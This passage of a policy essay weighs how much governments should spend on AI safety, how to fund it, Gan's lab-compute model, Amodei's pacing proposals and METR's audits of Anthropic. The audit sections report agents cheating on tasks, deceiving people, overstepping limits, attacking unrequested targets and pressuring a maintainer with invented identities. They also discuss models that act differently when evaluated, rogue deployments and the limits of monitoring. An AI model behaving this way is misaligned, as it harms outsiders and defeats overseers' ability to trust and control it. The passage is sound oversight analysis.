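A person's own risk of dying can be lower than these figures, because a catastrophe might not kill everyone. If it killed just over 10% of people, a 5% chance of it would mean a risk of about 0.5% for each person. The forecasts for 2050 therefore imply a personal risk between 0.1% and 5%, and Jones's 1% is reasonable within that range. But with matching units, the model implies spending nothing at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP at a 5% risk, and the experts' forecasts include both levels of risk.

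*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the assumption, made by Jones and others, that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would want to harm people. It looks at the incentives such an AI would have to help or hurt them. If the AI would often have reason to help, the right risk figure is lower.

### A case without Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reaches a similar conclusion using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Like Jones, they put no weight on future generations. They argue that treating the loss of all future people as an overwhelming harm would call for huge sacrifices that voters would reject, but that voters could accept a policy that benefits people alive today.

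Published estimates put the risk of a global catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, these estimates imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years.

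In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

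The 0.1-point estimate is as much a judgment as Jones's elasticity. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On Jones's baseline figures, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.004 points, some 20 times less, and this difference explains most of the disagreement about the right budget.

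Most of the money in the package goes to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. But a much smaller reduction in risk would justify this budget. On their assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also assume that governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis, which is less true in the United States than it was. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency is dropping it when setting limits on air pollution. An agency that no longer puts a dollar value on cleaner air may not accept a cost-benefit argument about AI.

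### What governments pay to prevent extinction

Judith Chevalier, another economist, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life shows what countries will pay. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. In 2022, the United States tested a way to deflect them by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid.

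Chevalier estimates that this programme halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out the American population, a reduction of about 12 in a million over ten years. That saves around 4,000 lives on average, at a cost of $3 billion on a generous estimate. The implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait. Spending is low even though asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it.

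One explanation is that people don't think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Another is that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the work to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that lets others pay for safety could also profit from developing AI faster.

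The asteroid figures are better evidence of what governments spend than of what they should spend, since governments may be underspending on asteroids too. But the free-rider problem does affect the calculation for smaller countries. A country with a tenth of America's population would save a tenth as many of its own citizens with the same research, so it has a good reason to share the cost.

### If every input is pessimistic

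In Jones's model, it is worth spending nothing if the risk is low and spending is ineffective, even before correcting the units. No budget above zero is therefore justified under every pessimistic assumption, but it is still possible to calculate how effective spending would need to be to be worthwhile.

The table values a life at $5 million, the lowest value in Jones's simulations, and counts only American lives. Like Shulman and Thornley, it discounts the benefit at 7% a year and assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit after ten years. The last two columns show how much of the risk the spending would have to remove to break even.

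| US spending over ten years | Cut in risk needed, percentage points | Share of a 0.1% risk | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0012 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| $100 billion | 0.012 | 12% | 1.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.12 | More than all of it | 12% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 0.36 | More than all of it | 36% |

If the risk is only one in a thousand, neither 1% of GDP a year nor Jones's $100 billion a year can be worth spending, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. A budget of $10 billion a year would have to remove about an eighth of the risk to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect when researchers can't yet measure how much their work reduces it.

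A budget of $1 billion a year is much easier to defend. It is about eight times what the British, American, Canadian and Indian governments now spend combined on the programmes counted earlier, and it would break even by removing just over 1% of a one-in-a-thousand risk. At Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, it would have to remove about 8% of that risk. The public money would need to achieve this on top of whatever foundations and companies already do.

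Smaller disasters strengthen the case for a budget of this size. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median chance of 62% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. Before discounting, lowering the chance of a single $100 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $1 billion. That would pay for the four governments' current programmes for about eight years, so even someone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could support that spending.

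Governments could start at around $1 billion a year and use part of the money to find out which safety work lowers the risk. If that work turned out to be as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume, much larger budgets would be worthwhile. If it were only as effective as Jones's baseline assumes, the risk would have to be above about 2.4% to justify a large increase.

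## Where extra money and compute for safety could come from

A government that wanted $1 billion a year for AI safety could use general taxation or make the AI industry pay. It could put a levy on chips, require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, or make them buy insurance from an insurer that funds research. The table gives a rough idea of what each would involve.

| Source | Who pays | Who chooses the research | What $1 billion a year would take |
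|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Agencies and grant panels | About $3 per American, if the US paid alone |
| Chip levy | Chip buyers, and probably their customers | Agencies and grant panels | A levy of about 0.2% |
| Minimum share | AI companies | The companies, within set rules | About 3% of research compute |
| Compulsory insurance | AI companies, through premiums | The insurer | $10 billion of premiums |

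The levy figure is based on the assumption that the five biggest American spenders put 65% of their $828 billion into servers and networking equipment, the same share as Alphabet. The minimum share is a percentage of the estimated $35 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on research and training compute in 2026. The insurance figure is based on the illustrative assumption that the insurer spends a tenth of its premiums on research.

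### Taxes and chip levies

Tax-funded grants can pay for research that no company wants, including tests that might make a company look bad. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so it is reasonable to ask taxpayers to contribute. The main weakness is that legislators can change the budget every year, and AI safety has to compete for money with hospitals, schools and the rest of science. Agencies can also be slow or choose projects badly.

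A levy would put more of the cost on the industry that creates the risk. Gan notes that Jones ends the paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. Legislators would set the rate and an agency would presumably hand out the money, so these grants could fail in the same ways as other grants.

The levy would also be poorly targeted. The five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so many companies that use chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos, would have to pay it. A 0.2% levy would raise money without changing how anyone uses chips. A much higher rate could slow AI development, but it would also make serving customers more expensive.

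Companies could avoid a national levy by building data centres abroad. The levy would also raise less in a slump, when donations might fall too. Gan cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers have different beliefs about the risks. A developer convinced that its model is safe may just pay the tax and carry on.

### A minimum share of company compute

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors argued in *Science* that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI and Anthropic's research and training compute this year would cost nearly $12 billion, more than five times their estimated safety spending. A company could meet much of that target by relabelling work it already planned.

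In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a way to make relabelling unprofitable. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

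One option in the proposal would require each frontier lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research or be donated to safety non-profits, leaving at most 5% for capability research. With an expected compute bill of $50 billion for 2026, OpenAI would have to spend at least $12.5 billion on safety and could spend at most $2.5 billion on capabilities, about a tenth of its estimated spending on research and training compute.

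The proposal is therefore mainly a way to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project thinks the 70% minimum alone would be enough to do that. It is confident that strict limits would make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about imposing them now. In the meantime, it wants to try a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

The government would set the percentages, companies would choose the projects, and auditors with access to the companies' systems would check the split. Companies would publish the code and results of whatever they ran on the safety share, with limited exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. The auditors then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a lab that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

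Publication could make the research less useful, though. A lab might protect its best methods by keeping them out of safety experiments, so the results might not apply to its newest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, which it could accept losing to capability work, and raise it once the rules were working. The 70% rule has a loophole, because an outside company could use a lab's models to generate training data and sell it back to the lab. Labs would have to agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' data.

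The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers incentives that would apply only if automated AI research passed a set risk threshold. Labs could respond by moving compute and staff to serving customers or to making further automation safer. If most labs moved them to serving customers, safety research would gain very little.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay for research that no single lab finds worthwhile. The project in the earlier $100 million example lost money for one lab but paid off for all the labs together. An insurer that covered every lab would have a similar reason to pay, because research that prevented accidents at any of them would reduce its claims. Insurers in other industries have funded safety research, audited their customers and lobbied for stricter rules, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

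Cristian Trout, who wrote that paper and works for an AI insurance company, thinks this is unlikely to happen in AI without legislation. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would ideally be a single specialised mutual, owned by its customers, and the law would stop a lab from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout expects compulsory cover for everyday product failures to help less, since market pressure already gives companies a reason to prevent them.

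Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Some insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to complete checklists and hide information. A single mutual insurer wouldn't have to compete on price, but the labs would own it and might prefer low premiums to expensive research. Nobody has the accident records needed to set a fair price for insuring against an AI catastrophe. An insurer can't pay out more than it owns, so the worst outcomes would remain largely uninsured.

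Stronger liability would give labs more reason to buy insurance, but few people think liability alone would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI needs regulation as well as liability, and agrees.

### How Gan models a lab's compute

Taxes, levies and premiums can pay for extra chips. A lab limited to its existing chips must take compute for safety from other uses. Gan's November 2026 model compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the reference case, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

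Capability progress depends on the formula

speed = φ(F) × √(xK).

F is the lab's capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. K is its total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. φ(F) is how much AI speeds up research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by 29% rather than 50%, and the lab would finish about four months late.

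The risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, builds up each month at the rate

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of moving to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. In the reference case, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn from watching its models in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

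### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from customers gives them less use of the models but doesn't slow the lab down. Taking compute from capability research slows the lab, which gives safety researchers more time, but the lab then operates each dangerous model for longer and customers wait longer for better ones. Customers may also wait longer for more compute, because the lab needs half its chips for capability research until that research is finished.

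Gan compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers, after customers have already given up enough to raise the safety share to 14.8%. Taking one more percentage point from capability research delays the finish by about three days. It removes 25% more risk than taking the point from customers, but customers may also lose more services. The table shows how much risk each option removes per unit of service lost.

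| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Risk removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.111 |

Capability research and customers are equally good sources of compute if customers get 63.5% of the lab's compute after the lab finishes. If they would get less, delay harms them relatively little, so capability research is the better source, while customers are the better source if they would get more. In the model, customers' share stays at 45% if they can use none of the freed chips and rises to 95% if they can use all of them.

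The answer also depends on research's current share of compute, because the larger that share is, the less research slows when it loses one percentage point. Above a share of about 64%, taking compute from capability research gives up less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work, especially as Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it can supply.

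That conclusion is uncertain because the 73% includes free users, Anthropic's internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone could be below 64%. The equivalent minimum for 2025 was 62%, which is below that threshold. OpenAI's research share also fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. That drop is large enough to reverse the conclusion if customers could use the freed chips.

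The filing also suggests that research takes up more of Anthropic's compute bill than the one-third assumed earlier in calculating the ratios of capability to safety spending. If paying customers used at most 27% of the compute, serving them cost no more than $2.4 billion in those six months, or 15% of revenue. If research and training took two-thirds of the bill, the ratio of the two labs' capability compute to all safety spending would rise from 8 to about 9.

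### How far the risk falls

At full speed, the lab in the model has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Raising the safety share by a constant amount lowers the risk to 58%, while concentrating the extra safety work at the start lowers it to 51%. The best schedule begins with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models are weaker then. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

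In these results, all the extra safety compute comes out of customers' share. Allowing cuts to capability research as well makes little difference at this level of sacrifice, but it matters more if customers can lose more.

| Services customers can lose | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if research can also be cut and customers can use the freed chips | Risk if research can also be cut and customers can't use them |
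|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The 75% risk figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example", along with a guess that good regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The model therefore can't show that safety research works, because it assumes this.

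If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research would remove less risk than taking it from customers. If researchers learned nothing, permanently giving research a smaller share of compute would increase the risk, since the lab would operate dangerous models for longer. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes. If the final model stayed as dangerous as it was then, there would still be a 99% chance of catastrophe even if the lab kept 14.5% of its compute on safety.

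### One lab and a regulator who can see everything

Gan's model has only one lab. A 12-month limit on delays represents the risk that a rival overtakes it, but no rival reacts to what the lab does. In practice, competitors that didn't slow down could take the lab's customers, and one of them could cause the catastrophe instead. A regulator could partly solve this problem by applying the same rule to every American lab.

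The regulator in the model also knows exactly how the lab uses its chips. Real companies don't yet keep such detailed accounts. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and its 6% estimate for safety relied on best-effort labels. In September 2026, six companies promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

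The hardest condition to meet is that safety work must be separable from capability work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Gan tests this problem by having a regulator choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. Not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk if safety work doesn't improve capabilities, but can add up to 5.9 points if it does. The increase is larger in the second case because the lab slows down less than expected and the regulator could have demanded more safety work at the same cost to customers. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety work speeds up capabilities than from learning whether it is less productive than expected.

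### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, because researchers would have had little to study, but that they can learn much more from today's models.

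Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that during the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried in September that a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each lab, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

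In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The essay also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period.

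These measures would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. These estimates are very uncertain. A waiting period doesn't by itself move compute to safety, since a lab could use the time to serve customers or prepare its next model.

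Competition may prevent even a modest slowdown. Mills reports that investors expect steadily better models, and that customers can switch to cheaper ones that anyone can download. President Trump has also refused to slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

The commercial objection is weaker if a law binds every American lab. If OpenAI raised its customers' share of compute from 50% to 70%, it would have 40% more compute to sell. As long as demand exceeds supply, its revenue might rise. But foreign developers could eventually offer better models, and American labs would then lose customers.

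The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two". Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which would probably require an agreement with China.

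People also disagree about who should control a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed a slowdown, which could help the company keep its lead. Labs that agreed on limits among themselves might also break competition law, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Congress could avoid both problems by setting the limits itself, but it would need either the signature of a president who opposes slowing down or enough votes to override a veto.

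## How independent audits of AI capabilities and alignment work

In an independent audit, people the company doesn't control examine an AI system or company to answer stated questions. One purpose is to check whether a company is following a rule, such as a limit on capability research or a minimum share of compute for safety. Such rules work only if somebody outside the company can check this. Auditors can also check how dangerous a model is and whether the evidence supports a company's safety claims.

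Some of the most detailed public examples come from METR, an American non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR calls its reports assessments and reviews rather than audits, and it has no legal power to demand anything from a company. But it follows much the same steps as an auditor.

### From the question to the published report

An audit needs questions that evidence can answer, such as whether a model can do a week of machine-learning research without help. "Is this model safe?" is too vague. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too general to verify or disprove. Cotra would therefore like outsiders to investigate open questions about risk, as scientists do, instead of only checking companies' claims.

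Auditors need access to models, staff and records. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. METR could also run the model for ten business days and read its step-by-step reasoning, which can help testers tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or barely tried.

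Records matter because some failures have nothing to do with the model itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who tested only the public version of the model, with its filters on, would have missed this.

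Access also makes the auditor a target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

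METR's own tests of Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research project with a written report and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such tests are seldom conclusive on their own, so auditors must also weigh other evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. The public would not have learned any of this if METR had reported only that Anthropic passed.

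Before an audit report is published, the company usually reads the draft and asks the auditors to remove secrets. It may have good reasons, since some details could help criminals or help competitors build more powerful models. But a company could also use this review to remove embarrassing findings. One safeguard is to let the auditors see what the company wants to cut from its own documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without its redactions.

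Cotra wants auditors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that there are limits. For instance, when METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, it described its methods but didn't share its prompts or code.

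### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability audit tests whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. An alignment audit examines what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to cause harm. A model that can write convincing lies may hardly ever tell one, so a capability audit doesn't establish whether a model is aligned.

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model might succeed with better instructions or more time, or might be hiding what it can do. Auditors also have to check that a success is real. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful attempts at its longer tasks, and counting those attempts would overstate the agents' abilities.

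No single test can show that a model is well aligned, because the worst behaviour may be very rare. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. If its true rate of bad behaviour is *p*, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the tests can't rule out a rate of almost 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic monitored more than a billion agent decisions in August, and at that rate about 3 million of them would be bad.

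That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in actual use. METR (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. A model that can do this could behave well during the audit and badly afterwards, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

Auditors can make their tests more realistic, look for signs of suspicion in a model's reasoning, or study how the model behaves in ordinary use. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence isn't available before a release, when it would be most useful.

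Another weakness of standard alignment tests, Cotra points out, is that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on the tests. Capability tests share this weakness, but a model still has to solve the problems in them, and testers can write new ones it hasn't seen. There is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

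METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers capabilities and alignment separately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR measured capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information about how the companies used AI agents. When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

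To assess alignment, METR collected real incidents and judged how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it tried to hide this. It gave little weight to standard tests of a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

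METR needed evidence about both capabilities and alignment to reach its conclusion. It thought the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so an audit like this can go out of date quickly.

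### METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on AI's role in Anthropic's research. Automated research is a safety concern because AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people learn to control them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

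The METR team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. By mid-October, six METR employees had workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

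METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the earlier scores of Anthropic's models understated their abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

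METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. These figures concern benchmark scores, and METR was unsure how closely those scores tracked ability in messier real work.

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

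The threshold appears to depend on whether AI has doubled the speed of research. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

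The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so it hardly matters which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. It matters more that readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to it the company thought it was. METR could tell them because it had read the private version, which is a good argument for giving auditors access to internal documents.

METR's evidence on the acceleration is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and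 forecasts.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. A second auditor could read the full version and say publicly whether the conclusions follow from it, which would protect the secrets and make readers less dependent on one organisation.

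### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs. But it uses a lot of free model access from the companies, and its staff at Anthropic use the company's offices and equipment. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, this part of METR's work would stop, though METR wouldn't go bankrupt.

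In finance, companies pay their own auditors, and the largest technology companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year. This creates a risk that auditors will go easy on clients to keep their contracts. Financial auditors work under legal rules on conflicts of interest and accounting standards that define correct reporting. AI auditing has no settled equivalent of either, so AI auditors paid by the companies they audit would have more room to favor their clients. Public prices for AI audits are hard to find.

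Donors pay for METR's work, which avoids that problem. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. But donors can have their own interests. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, whose budget for 2025–26 was £66 million. As a state auditor, the institute doesn't need to win contracts from companies, but it relies on their cooperation for early access to models, and OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to its Alignment Project. Foundation-funded auditors can also receive state money. The institute helps fund METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

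Public auditors can also make mistakes. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to an Anthropic account that Bot Mutiny reported. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. Whoever pays for an audit needs to decide in advance who is responsible if a test affects outsiders.

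Audits like METR's are cheap compared with the companies' other costs. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work, which costs roughly $265,000 at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for a researcher, excluding the free model access. Permanent teams of six people at six companies would cost about $18 million a year, or 15% of what the British, American, Canadian and Indian governments spend on the safety programmes counted earlier. Finding 36 qualified people would probably be harder than raising the money.

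The choice of auditor may matter as much as the source of the money. Anthropic invited METR to assess it and agreed the terms. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore can't confirm Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute goes to safety.

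In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed the conflict of interest and had a colleague who had none review that person's work.

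METR's record partly answers Gyges. An auditor under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to have called the company's evidence inadequate in May or drawn attention to its redactions in November. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't make them leave.

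A company's control over publication varies a lot, even between one auditor's reports on the same company. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), explains that the reviewers saw only the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions. The table compares that review with three other METR projects at Anthropic.

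| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could block publication or redact; did neither |
| Automated research review, November | The private Risk Report and other internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |
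| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Same terms; removed most of the most informative evidence |

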